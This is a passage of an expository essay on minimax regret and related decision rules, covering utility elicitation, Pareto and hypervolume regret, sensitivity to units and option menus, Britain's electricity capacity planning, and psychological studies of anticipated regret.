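Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared rules for picking the next question. Their program asks about gambles like Dave's. Each answer raises the lower limit on an outcome's utility or reduces the upper one, so the worst regret can never rise. Because the answer can't be predicted, a cautious rule is to choose the question whose less helpful answer would reduce the worst regret most. In simulations, every question often had one possible answer that would not reduce the worst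 regret at all, so the rule gave no reason to ask any of them. The program always got stuck within five questions, with an average worst regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A better rule weights the improvement from each answer by the probability of getting it. In an auction problem with 27 possible decisions and 40 simulated users, this rule brought the average worst regret below 0.1 within 20 questions. By then the true regret, which the researchers could calculate because they had made up the users' utility functions, was close to zero. To estimate the probabilities, the program treats all the remaining utility functions as equally likely. It uses this assumption only to pick questions and still scores decisions by their worst regret. If the assumption is wrong, the program may need more questions, but its guarantee still holds.

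Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, applied the idea to a larger problem, in which rental cars differ in 26 attributes and the utility function has 378 unknown parameters. At each step, their program compares the car it would recommend with the alternative that could cause the most regret, then looks for the question whose answer could reduce that regret most. With 20 simulated users, most versions of the program reduced worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

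Most of the questions were about a few related attributes at a time, with some of the others held at standard levels. Answers to such questions can show how much a user likes one kind of engine compared with another, but not how much engines matter compared with price. The worst regret fell to zero only in the versions that also included questions about whole cars, which put the different groups of attributes on one scale. Similarly, a doctor could ask the patient any number of questions about levels of independence alone and learn nothing about how many years a point is worth.

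The number of questions can be small even with many dimensions. The program by Benabbou and colleagues asked at most 25 questions to plan routes through 300 cities with seven objectives. But a guarantee of small worst regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, which is partly why Zilberstein and colleagues estimated weights in their heart-transplant study. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows that removing an option can even change how minimax regret ranks the rest.

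All the simulated users in these experiments had a definite utility function, so they could answer every question. A real patient might be unable to choose between A and C, however long she thinks about it. If the program makes her choose anyway, it will cut the set in half based on an arbitrary answer and report that one treatment has no regret. It would be better for the program to let her decline, record that she did, and keep both halves. The remaining range would then include a part that no further question can remove, and a doctor should know how large that part is.

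### Pareto regret

Another approach counts only the losses that everyone should accept, whatever weights they use. Guan and Xu (2026), in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, study a program that chooses repeatedly from the same options and gets a result with several dimensions each time. Pareto regret is the largest uniform improvement that one fixed alternative offers over what the program got, on every dimension. For a single choice of option $a$, with value $a_d$ on dimension $d$, it is

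$$P(a)=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{b\in M}\min_d\,(b_d-a_d)\Bigr\}.$$

For each alternative $b$, we find its smallest advantage over $a$ across all dimensions. We then take the largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative.

Treatments A, B and C each have a Pareto regret of 0, because every alternative is worse than the chosen treatment on some dimension. Another treatment, E, gives five years and an independence rating of 4. Its Pareto regret is 1, because B beats it by one year and one point. A and C don't raise that figure, because each is worse than E on one dimension.

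The smallest of several numbers is never greater than a weighted average of them. So for any weights $w_d$ that add up to 1, with none negative,

$$P(a)\le\max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{b\in M}\sum_d w_d\,(b_d-a_d)\Bigr\}.$$

The right-hand side is the regret score under those weights, so Pareto regret is never higher than the bottom of the range. E's regret score is always one more than B's, so its range is 1.5 to 5 and its Pareto regret is 1. The extra 0.5 at the bottom of the range comes from the coin toss between A and C, which Pareto regret leaves out because it compares E only with single treatments.

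A positive Pareto regret is therefore strong evidence of a mistake. A patient who chose E over B did worse on both years and independence, so she can't defend her choice by saying that the two are incommensurable. But a Pareto regret of zero is far too easy to achieve. Suppose we add cost as a third dimension, and all the treatments cost the same. No alternative has any advantage on cost, so its smallest advantage is never more than zero and every treatment scores 0, including E. Removing such dimensions helps only a little, since a dimension on which the options differ by at most 0.01 will still keep every score at or below 0.01.

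Guan and Xu point out that a program can also score zero when an alternative is better on one dimension and equal on the rest. Suppose a new treatment gives ten years and an independence rating of 9, making it the best of all. A has a Pareto regret of 0 because it gives just as many years, even though its independence rating is seven points lower. C also scores 0 because it matches the new treatment on independence, even though it gives seven fewer years. B is less extreme than either, but it scores 4 because it is four years and four points worse than the new treatment.

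### Learning from one dimension

If we put all the weight in the inequality on one dimension, it implies that Pareto regret is at most the larger of zero and the regret on that dimension. Regret on one dimension can be negative over many rounds, because a program that switches between options may do better than any option it could have stuck with. So a program that learns by trial and error can keep its Pareto regret small by picking one dimension in advance and learning to do well on it.

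Guan and Xu prove that no program can do better than this in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Suppose there are $K$ options and $T$ rounds, with $K$ at least 4 and $T$ at least 6, and each result is between 0 and 1 on two or more dimensions. Let $U_0$ be the largest total that any option would earn on any dimension over all the rounds. The lowest worst-case Pareto regret that a program can achieve, on average over its own random choices, is of the order of

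$$\min\bigl\{U_0,\sqrt{KU_0}\bigr\}.$$

An existing algorithm, Poly-INF, reaches this rate using any single dimension. It requires $U_0$ as an input, but Guan and Xu give a version that does not. Since $U_0$ is at most $T$, the Pareto regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula.

A dimension is easy if one option gets the maximum result on it in every round. If the program is told which dimension is easy, it can use it to rule out options and keep its total Pareto regret to $K-1$ or less, however many rounds there are. If it is told only that an easy dimension exists, its regret can still grow with the square root of the number of rounds. It doesn't need to search for the easy dimension, though, because learning from any other dimension gives the same rate in the worst case.

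The theorem guarantees nothing about the dimensions the program ignores. Suppose a hospital's program uses only years of life to choose between A and the new treatment. Both give ten years, so the program ranks them equally and might give A to every patient. After a thousand patients, its Pareto regret would be zero, even though each patient would have seven fewer points of independence than with the new treatment. A hospital that cares about several dimensions should not take a low Pareto regret as evidence that the program accounts for all of them.

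### Average regret and hypervolume regret

*A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations* (Paria, Kandasamy and Póczos, 2018) averages regret over many scoring functions, each of which weights the objectives differently. The user supplies a probability distribution over the weights, and the score is the expected regret under that distribution. One of the paper's examples is a chemist who wants a drug that is soluble and potent but not toxic. If the chemist gives little probability to weights that ignore toxicity, the program will spend little time on potent drugs that are too toxic to use.

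Averaging gives every treatment a single number, and for one choice it has the same effect as picking one weight. In a weighted sum, the average utility of a treatment is its utility at the average weight $\bar w$, so

$$\text{average regret of }a=\text{average of }\max_{b\in M}U_w(b)\;-\;U_{\bar w}(a).$$

The first term is the same for every treatment, so the ranking depends only on the average $\bar w$. If all values of $w$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average is one half, and A and C tie for first place ahead of B. If the average is slightly higher, A wins. Treating all values of $w$ as equally likely is not obviously neutral, because it differs from treating all exchange rates between years and points as equally likely. Broome's account of how one career can come closer to being better does not need such a distribution, because it requires only that the sharpenings on which one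 option wins include all those on which another does.

Paria and colleagues instead use the average to find a good set of options. They score a set by its best option under each weight. A shortlist of A and C has an average regret of zero, because one of them is best whatever $w$ is. The patient could then choose between them when she knows more about what she wants.

Hypervolume regret uses areas instead of weights. On a graph with years on one axis and independence on the other, each treatment is a point. It covers the rectangle between that point and a reference point, such as no extra years and an independence rating of 0. This rectangle contains every result that the treatment matches or beats. Hypervolume regret is the area that all the treatments cover together minus the area that the chosen one covers. With three or more dimensions, the area becomes a volume. Paria and colleagues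 note that programs that look for the largest expected gain in volume become impractical with several objectives, because the computing time grows exponentially with their number.

The table compares the four measures. The average treats all values of $w$ as equally likely, and the reference point is at zero on both axes.

| Treatment | Range over all weights | Pareto regret | Average regret | Hypervolume regret |
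|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 7 | 0 | 1.75 | 30 |
| B | 0.5 to 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 20 |
| C | 0 to 7 | 0 | 1.75 | 23 |
| E | 1.5 to 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 30 |

B has the lowest hypervolume regret but a higher average regret than A or C. The measures disagree because each weighs years against independence differently. Pareto regret uses no explicit weights, but when it takes the smaller of two advantages, it treats one year and one point as equal. Average regret depends on the distribution of weights. Hypervolume regret multiplies a treatment's years by its independence rating, so a 1% increase in either has the same effect. Measuring life in months instead of years would make all the areas twelve times larger but leave their order unchanged.

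The order depends on the reference point. Suppose the doctor thinks only independence above a rating of 2 is worth anything, and moves the reference point to that rating. A then covers no area, B covers 18 and C covers 21. The three treatments together cover 30, so the regrets become 30, 12 and 9, and C replaces B as the treatment with the least regret.

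## Whether the score survives a change of units, weights or options

Moving the reference point put C ahead of B on hypervolume regret, although the treatments and the patient stayed the same. Other choices can look just as harmless, such as whether to record life in years or months, which weights to start from, and which options to include. If a different choice would have reversed the result, we learn little from it about what the patient lost.

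### Years or months

With weights of one half each, treatments A, B and C scored 6, 5.5 and 6 and had regrets of 0, 0.5 and 0. Suppose a clerk records the extra life in months instead of years but keeps the weights. The scores become 61, 38.5 and 22.5, and the regrets become 0, 22.5 and 38.5. C, which was tied for best, is now last. If the clerk had used decades, C would have been best and A last.

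A weight has no meaning until we know its unit, so equal weights are not neutral. If life is measured in years, equal weights make a year worth one point of independence. If the clerk switches to months and keeps the weights equal, a month becomes worth one point, and he has changed the patient's exchange rate by a factor of twelve. To keep the rate the same, he has to divide the weight on life by twelve when he converts years to months.

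The same correction works for any number of dimensions. If we replace each value $x_d$ with $c_dx_d+e_d$, where $c_d$ is positive, and each weight $w_d$ with $w_d/c_d$, the weighted difference between options $b$ and $a$ stays the same:

$$\sum_d \frac{w_d}{c_d}\bigl[(c_db_d+e_d)-(c_da_d+e_d)\bigr]=\sum_d w_d(b_d-a_d).$$

In measurement theory, a statement about measured quantities is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of scale that preserves the facts. "C has less regret than B" passes this test if the weights express a rate that the patient supplied, such as one point per year, but not if someone simply set them to one half. Without a rate from the patient, any weighted sum that counts both dimensions can favour either A or C, depending on the unit of time.

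Combining dimensions is harder when their scales are of different types, a problem the philosophers Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel have studied. Extra years form a ratio scale, because zero extra years is not an arbitrary starting point. We have assumed that each step on the independence rating is equally large, but the rating might be only a ranking. In that case a nurse could just as well record B's independence as 7, since 7 still lies between A's 2 and C's 9. With life in years and equal weights, B would then score 6.5 and become the best treatment. A rate of one point per year does not prevent this, because a "point" no longer has a fixed size. Someone would first have to find out how much the patient values the step from 2 to 5 compared with the step from 5 to 9, for instance by asking about gambles.

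### Regret as a percentage

Dividing regret by the value of the best option gives a regret ratio:

$$\frac{\max_{b\in M}U(b)-U(a)}{\max_{b\in M}U(b)}.$$

In *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions*, Qi, Zuo and colleagues (2018) use this ratio to choose which few items a website should show its customers. In one example, a shop displays three of its six computers to a customer who gives equal weight to processor speed and brand recognition. The best computer on display scores 41.15 for her and the best in the shop scores 45.85, so her regret ratio is about 10%.

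The ratio is the same whether we measure overall utility in dollars or cents, but it depends on the unit of each dimension. The speeds in the example run from 1.7 to 3.0 and the brand scores from 50 to 90, so a customer who gives them equal weight ends up preferring the computer with the slowest processor. Similarly, B's regret ratio is 8% when we measure life in years and 37% when we measure it in months.

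Qi and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the dimensions instead of adding them, after raising each value to a power that acts as its weight. If both powers are one half, a treatment's score is the square root of its years times its independence rating. A scores 4.47, B 5.48 and C 5.20, so their regret ratios are 18%, 0% and 5%. Switching to months multiplies every score by the same factor, as it does the areas in hypervolume regret, so the ratios stay the same.

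This method requires a meaningful zero on both dimensions. If the hospital rated independence from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every rating would go up by one, and A would tie with C instead of scoring below it. A treatment with a rating of 0 scores zero, however many years it adds. This score does not suit someone who would welcome ten more years even if she needed help with everything.

For weighted sums, the largest regret ratio over all possible weights also doesn't depend on the choice of units. If we measure in months instead of years, every set of weights has a matching set that gives the same ratios, so the largest ratio stays the same. It always occurs when one dimension gets all the weight. A's worst ratio is 78%, because A misses seven of the nine points of independence she could have had. C's is 70%, because C misses seven of ten years. B misses four of nine points and four of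 ten years, so its worst ratio is 44%, the lowest of the three.

The result still depends on where we start counting. Suppose the patient would live five years without treatment, and we count all her remaining years instead of only the extra ones. C then gives her 8 years out of a possible 15, and its worst ratio falls from 70% to 47%.

### The balanced option

We can also score each treatment by its largest shortfall from the best value on any dimension. These shortfalls are 7 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, which match the tops of the ranges over all weights. B ranks first because its largest shortfall is the smallest, although no weighted sum can make it the best treatment. If we measure life in months instead of years, the largest shortfalls become 7, 48 and 84, and A ranks first.

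*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) studies this kind of disagreement on two artificial design problems. Each problem has two criteria that run from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and a curve of Pareto-optimal designs. Frommann varied the weight on the first criterion from 0.01 to 0.99 and recorded which design came out best under each scoring function.

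On one curve, the weighted sum always chose a design at one end, with the best possible value on one criterion and the worst on the other. A function based mainly on the largest weighted shortfall could choose designs in between. Lower values are better here, and the most balanced design has a value of about 0.56 on both criteria, while the average at either end is 0.5. With equal weights, the balanced design therefore has a regret of about 0.06 on the weighted sum, which makes it almost the worst design on the curve, although it is the best when judged by the largest shortfall.

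On the other curve, both functions could choose designs near the balanced one. So two scoring functions may agree on one set of options and disagree sharply on another, even if the chooser's weights stay the same. A scoring function's success on past decisions is therefore weak evidence that it will work on new ones if the new options lie on a curve of a different shape.

### A fourth treatment

Suppose the doctor can also offer treatment D, which adds 18 years of life but leaves the patient with an independence rating of 0. The table gives the regret scores with and without D. The weighted sum uses equal weights, with life measured in years.

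| Treatment | Weighted sum, without D | Weighted sum, with D | Largest shortfall, without D | Largest shortfall, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| D | not offered | 0 | not offered | 9 |

Under the weighted sum, D becomes the best treatment and the regret of each of the others rises by 3, so their order stays the same. With a single fixed scoring function and outcomes known for certain, adding an option never changes the order of the others, because it can raise only the maximum from which we subtract their scores.

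If the patient instead judges options by their largest shortfall, adding D changes the one she should take from B to A, even though she does not take D. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because it seems that an option she turns down should not affect her choice among the rest. Decision theorists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Adding an option can also change the ranking by regret ratio. With D included, B still has the smallest worst ratio, at 67% against 78% for A. But if D offered 30 years instead of 18, B's worst ratio would be 80% and A would rank first.

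One common remedy for arbitrary units makes even weighted sums depend on which options are on the menu. An analyst rescales each dimension so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, and it no longer matters whether she used years or months. With equal weights, A, B and C then score 0.50, 0.43 and 0.50. When D joins the menu, the range of years grows from 7 to 15 and the range of independence from 7 to 9, and the scores become 0.34, 0.38 and 0.50. B now ranks above A, although neither treatment has changed. The analyst could instead fix the ranges in advance, say at 0 to 20 years and 0 to 10 points. That removes the dependence on the menu, but with equal weights it sets an exchange rate of two years per point.

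### Decoys

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that if an option is better than every other option in some state, adding a suitable decoy option can make it the minimax regret choice. The decoy in their proof is sometimes too weak, but a more extreme one always works.

The table of three acts from Bonanno's work shows how adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. The largest regrets were 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret chose the second act and ranked the first act last. Suppose a fourth act pays 30 dollars in state 1 and 1 dollar in each of the other states. The first three acts now fall short of the best payoff in state 1 by 20, 29 and 26, and the new act falls short by 29 in state 2. These are now the largest regrets, so minimax regret chooses the first act. If the fourth act instead pays 1 dollar in states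 1 and 2 and 19 dollars in state 3, minimax regret chooses the third act.

Minimax regret can change its selection when an option is added or removed, which can matter when firms compete for public money. Britain's electricity system operator has used this rule, which planners call "least worst regret", to decide which grid improvements should go ahead. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose combined cost is the sum of their separate costs. With all three available, the rule selects only Y. Without Z, it selects both X and Y. So whether X goes ahead depends on whether Z is available, even though the rule selects Z in neither case. A firm that wanted to stop X could have a reason to propose a project like Z.

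The minimax regret rule can also give different answers depending on whether planners consider projects together or separately. Suppose two identical projects face the same two scenarios. Building either one leads to a regret of 3 in the first scenario, and not building it leads to a regret of 4 in the second. Considered separately, each project should go ahead, because 3 is less than 4. Considered together, the maximum regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building one, so planners following the rule would build only one.

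One possible defence against decoys is to measure each option's shortfall from the median option instead of the best one, because a single extreme decoy has much less influence on the median. Measuring from the mean does not help, since a sufficiently extreme decoy can move the mean by any amount. But the median version is no longer regret in Savage's sense. Someone who picked the best option would have a negative score, and someone who picked the median option would score zero even if she had missed something much better.

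Anderson and Zachary also prove that other regret rules share this problem. Suppose a rule combines the regrets in different scenarios into one number that varies continuously with them and never falls when one of them rises. With three or more options, the rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it is equivalent to minimizing expected cost for some set of probabilities. In that case, the best result in each scenario changes every option's score by the same amount, as it did when we averaged regret over weights, so we could leave regret out and compare expected costs. Any other rule of this kind will sometimes let an unchosen option affect the choice.

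### Whether regret ought to depend on the menu

An obvious reply to Chernoff is that regret should depend on the options, because it concerns what else a person could have had. When D is available, a patient who takes B gives up 12 years instead of 4, and it would be odd if she had no more to regret.

This reply justifies a change in the size of her regret, but it is less convincing as a defence of a change in the order. Adding D increases what she misses under each of A, B and C by eight years, so it gives her no new reason to prefer A to B on balance. The order changes because the rule counts only the largest loss. B's largest loss rises from 4 to 12, while A's rises only from 7, in independence, to 8, in years.

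If someone wants to minimize the strongest complaint she could later have about her choice, she has a reason to switch from B to A. But the switch is hard to justify for a doctor who uses minimax regret because she doesn't know the patient's exchange rate, since she learns nothing about that rate from the existence of D.

Other defenders of minimax regret derive it from axioms. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms, published by Jörg Stoye in 2011, that together imply the rule. Two of them replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives with weaker conditions. Under the first, adding an option cannot change the choice among the others if no option's outcome depends on the scenario. Under the second, adding an option cannot change that choice if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

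The second condition rules out many decoys. Treatment E, with five years and a rating of 4, cannot affect the choice between A, B and C, because on each dimension the menu already contains an option at least as good. D can affect it because it offers 18 years, more than any other treatment. So under the axioms, an unchosen option can influence the choice only if it would be best in some scenario or, in this example, on some dimension.

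The axioms cannot settle the central question of whether it is acceptable for the list of options to matter, since someone who shares Chernoff's view will reject the weaker conditions as too weak. Anderson and Zachary point out that any rule that does not imply probabilities for the scenarios will break some axiom that a person might reasonably want. People who use minimax regret avoid stating probabilities but have to accept that the result depends on which options are listed.

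### The price of a blackout

Each year, the operator of Britain's electricity system recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure for future winters. The government then pays companies, through auctions held about four years and one year ahead, to make that capacity available. There may be blackouts if it secures too little, while consumers pay for power stations they do not need if it secures too much. The operator has long used least worst regret to decide how much to recommend.

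Regret has a practical advantage over total cost here. Some scenarios may involve large expenses unrelated to generating capacity, such as building a hydrogen network to heat homes. A planner who minimized the worst total cost would have to estimate these expenses, which might then determine the choice. These expenses cancel out of regret because they are the same whatever the planner chooses.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the worst regret led to 0.329. The lowest average any rule could achieve is 0.325, so minimax regret did nearly as well as a rule designed to minimize average cost.

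Blackouts and spare power stations are unlike outcomes, and the operator compares them in pounds. The 2015 report that Anderson and Zachary examine prices each megawatt-hour (MWh) of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt (MW) of new capacity at £49,000. For scenario $i$ and capacity $x$, the cost is

$$C_i(x)=17{,}000\times E_i(x)+49{,}000\times x,$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the number of MWh that the operator expects to be unable to supply that winter.

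These two prices determine how many hours of shortage are acceptable. Suppose the operator expects a shortage for $L$ hours. One more MW of capacity would supply one more MWh in each of those hours, so it would save $L$ MWh, worth $17{,}000L$ pounds. It is worth buying as long as this is more than £49,000. The balance is at

$$L=\frac{49{,}000}{17{,}000}\approx 2.9\text{ hours a year},$$

which is close to the government's official standard of 3 hours.

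Doubling the price of a blackout would halve the tolerance to about 1.4 hours. The UK government's *Capacity Market Impact Assessment* (2013) used a price of £17,000 in its main case, £10,000 in its low case and £30,000 in its high case. With capacity still at £49,000, the tolerance would be 4.9 hours at the low price and 1.6 hours at the high price. Anyone who disputes the 3-hour standard is therefore also disputing the price put on a blackout.

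The government has kept the 3-hour standard and the capacity price of £49,000 per MW per year for the auctions planned for March 2027, according to *Capacity Market reset* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), an independent group that reviews the operator's work for the government, noted that the prices of capacity and of a blackout are both more than ten years old. The price of a blackout is therefore presumably still £17,000. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* recently surveyed customers and estimated it at £23,271 in 2025 prices, almost the same as the 2011 estimate of £23,575, adjusted for inflation. A planner could not simply put the new figure into the formula with the old price of capacity, because the two are in pounds of different years.

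NERA also found a real case of the problem with years and months. Customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but they use more electricity in winter, so the value per MWh is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household would want £12 to accept an hour's power cut in winter, when it uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours, and £10 in summer, when it uses 0.5. An hour without power is then worse in winter, but a lost MWh costs £15,000 in winter and £20,000 in summer. NERA suggests it may be time to stop reporting the value per MWh.

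The Panel of Technical Experts pointed out that, under British law, an hour counts as a shortage once the operator has to take special measures to protect supplies, even if nobody loses power. But the government apparently based its price for lost load on estimates of the cost of actual disconnections. If so, £17,000 is too high a price for many of the hours that count as shortages.

### Two scenarios out of nineteen

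The 2015 report considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, of which five were main scenarios and 14 were variations, such as a colder winter or less renewable generation. Least worst regret gave a recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme variations, one in each direction, determined this figure. Changing the other 17 scenarios would not have changed the recommendation, so long as none became more extreme than those two.

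This follows from a general result. If a planner chooses $n$ continuous quantities, and the regrets satisfy some mild conditions, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer. Here she chooses only one quantity, so two scenarios are enough. A planner who uses minimax regret does not have to give each scenario a probability, but she has to decide which extreme scenarios are plausible enough to include, and that may be just as arbitrary.

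The formula also explains why the rule tends to buy more than the middle of the range. The expected amount of unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity grows, at some rate $\lambda$. Let $t$ be the amount by which the planner buys less than would be best in a given scenario, with $t$ negative if she buys more. Her regret in that scenario is then approximately

$$\frac{49{,}000}{\lambda}\bigl(e^{\lambda t}-1-\lambda t\bigr).$$

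The exponential term makes regret grow faster and faster the further she underbuys, while regret from overbuying grows at an almost steady rate. So to make the regrets in the two extreme scenarios equal, she has to buy more than the midpoint between them. The blackout price does not appear in the expression because it affects only the best capacity in each scenario. Doubling it would raise the best capacity in every scenario and the recommendation by the same amount.

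By choosing this way, the operator has secured more reliability than the official standard requires. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024) warned that one proposed target, 6.8 GW for an auction one year ahead, might be criticised as increasingly risk averse. In the operator's central forecast, that target meant an expected shortage of only about 0.1 hours a year. To justify aiming for 0.1 hours by weighing costs, the government would have had to price a blackout at about £490,000 per MWh, almost 29 times the official figure.

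The *Winter Outlook 2025–26* from NESO, the current system operator, put that winter's expected shortage below 0.1 hours as well. That figure also reflects new batteries and a net increase in gas-fired generation, so it is weaker evidence than the 2024 target of what the government wanted.

In 2025, the operator added 0.4 GW to the capacity recommended under least worst regret, bringing the total for the auction one year ahead to 5.8 GW. It called the addition a risk premium. The operator had begun to model more of the uncertainty with probability distributions, which left fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. The calculation then gave a lower capacity than the operator thought necessary to match earlier levels of reliability. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported the "ad hoc" addition but took it as a sign of the method's limitations. It recommended that the government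 consider updating the reliability standard and the prices it is based on.

The operator added 0.4 GW again in 2026, for a total of 5.0 GW, and the panel again supported it. The update to the standard was still pending, and nobody had changed the prices in the meantime. Shanks (2026) confirmed in a letter to the operator, *Security of Electricity Supply*, that the minister accepted the total. The panel attributed the need for the premium to the sparser list of scenarios, as we would expect if the extremes on the list determine the answer.

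The premium may be sensible, but it does not come from the regret score. The operator and the panel found the score's recommendation too low for the level of reliability that ministers had accepted before. It is hard to see why the government should pay for another 0.4 GW if the prices in the formula are right. If earlier decisions are the real standard, those prices do not represent what the government wants.

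### Giving the extremes less weight

A planner can put some information about probability back into the calculation instead of adjusting the answer by hand. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping each extreme scenario with a less extreme core scenario and requiring that the extreme one be no more likely than the core one. In a group of two, the extreme scenario can then have at most half of the group's probability. The planner still minimizes the worst result, but only across the probabilities that meet this requirement, so an extreme scenario can no longer determine the answer by itself.

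*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) goes further by giving each probability distribution a weight. In its example, a robot has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes and thinks that either one or ten broke. It can carry on with the delivery, go back for new cupcakes or stop to check, with the following results.

| Action | One broken | Ten broken |
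|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If both possibilities are equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility, by one unit. If the probability of ten broken cupcakes rises to 51%, going back is best, and if it falls to 49%, carrying on is best. Minimax regret does not depend on these probabilities. The largest regret is 10,000 for carrying on or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot should check.

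But suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 990 cupcakes are intact. It is now much more likely that only one broke, but ten broken cupcakes are still possible, so under ordinary minimax regret the robot should still check. Halpern and Leung's version gives each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for hypotheses that fit the evidence poorly. The robot multiplies its expected regret under each hypothesis by that weight before looking for the worst case. If only the hypothesis that one cupcake broke keeps a weight near 1, the robot should carry on.

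An electricity planner could do the same with an extreme winter. If its weight were one half, a regret of £200 million in that scenario would count as £100 million. The planner would have to defend the weight, but as evidence came in she could revise it more easily than a decision to include or exclude the scenario.

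## Whose regret counts, and when it is measured

Britain's electricity operator calculates regret from official prices, which stay the same until the government changes them. A patient's regret score has to come from her own judgement, which can change with time, with new attachments and with what she learns about the treatments she turned down. A doctor could avoid some of this variation by using only the patient's preferences on the day she chooses. But a patient who has lived with treatment B for a year knows things about it that she could not have known beforehand, and it seems wrong to ignore them.

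### Predicting regret

A patient who wants to avoid later regret has to predict how much she would feel. People usually expect a near miss to hurt more than a clear loss. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) tested this in four studies in *Looking forward to looking backward*. In the first, students played a game in which they arranged household products by price in two different ways, then chose one arrangement to enter. Some students predicted how they would feel if the arrangement they had rejected was correct (a near miss) or if neither was (a clear loss). Others experienced one of these results. The students who made predictions expected much more regret after a near miss, but those who had one felt no more regret than those who had clearly lost. In the other studies, subway riders made the same mistake about just missing a train.

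Gilbert and colleagues think people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. If so, someone who gives up money or health to avoid regret may be doing so unnecessarily.

But the losing students had received a small consolation prize, which may have softened the loss. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar game without one and found the opposite. On a 225-millimetre line, students who narrowly lost marked their regret at 146 millimetres on average, while those who only imagined a narrow loss marked theirs at 104. In a card game afterwards, 78% of those who had narrowly lost declined to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined it.

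These averages leave out 12 of the 30 students who narrowly lost, because those 12 doubted what the experimenters had told them. They reported less regret, and including them would lower the group's average from 146 to about 125. Leaving them out is reasonable, since someone who doubts that she nearly won has no near miss to regret, but the result then depends on only 18 people.

*Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports errors in both directions. People who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation had predicted more regret than they felt, while students who got better marks than expected had predicted slightly too little. So the patient cannot correct her prediction by always reducing it.

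### Actions and inactions over the years

Even a patient who could predict her regret perfectly would have to choose a date to predict it for. In an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Paul considers switching to another company's shares but keeps his own, and Mr George switches. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people who would feel more regret, 92% said Mr George, who had acted. Yet when people look back on their lives, they often talk about what they failed to do.

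Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their inactions more in the long run. They asked 80 students about Dave and Jim, who are both only moderately happy at their university. Dave stays, Jim transfers, and both wish they had done the opposite. Most of the students (76%) thought Jim would feel more regret at first, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. In another study, 32 adults compared the action and the inaction they most regretted. When they considered only the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but 84% regretted the inaction more when they considered their whole lives.

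Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons. People often repair mistaken actions, for instance by leaving a bad job. The fears that stopped them from acting seem weaker later on. And the bad results of an action are limited to what happened, while someone who didn't act can keep imagining more good things that would have followed if she had. The last reason is a particular problem for a regret score, which should compare her outcome with the alternative she really had. After twenty years, she may be comparing it with something much better than that alternative.

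Later studies found a weaker pattern. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated several of the studies with nearly 1,000 people online. It reproduced the results for Dave and Jim, with smaller effects, but not the change over time in people's own regrets. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) analysed answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Of the visitors who thought about the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than an inaction, compared with 51% of those who thought about their whole lives. Regret shifted slightly towards inaction, but inactions did not overtake actions. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the visitors were too young to have long-term regrets.

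These studies count which regret people pick as the greater, but those counts are a poor guide to how strong the regrets are. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) asked 500 New Zealanders to describe the greatest regret of their lives and rate its intensity. Slightly more than half described an inaction, but those who described an action gave slightly higher ratings. The feelings may also differ in kind. In *Varieties of regret*, Gilovich and Medvec worked with Kahneman, who had disagreed with them, and found that regrets about actions tend to be hot, like anger, while regrets about inactions tend to be wistful or despairing. Putting both on one scale also requires deciding how much wistfulness equals a given amount of anger.

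A score would have a problem if the option that even one patient regretted more changed over time, though the evidence does not show that this happens to everyone. Suppose she would rate her regret about having an operation at 60 after a month and 30 after ten years, and her regret about refusing it at 40 after a month and 50 after ten years. Refusing would minimise her regret after a month, but having the operation would minimise it after ten years. The average of the two dates is 45 for both options, so the answer depends entirely on how much weight she gives to each date.

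The date can also determine who is alive to answer. Suppose patients would die within weeks without treatment, and some choose A, some B and some C. C adds only three years, so a survey five years later would reach patients who chose A or B but nobody who chose C.

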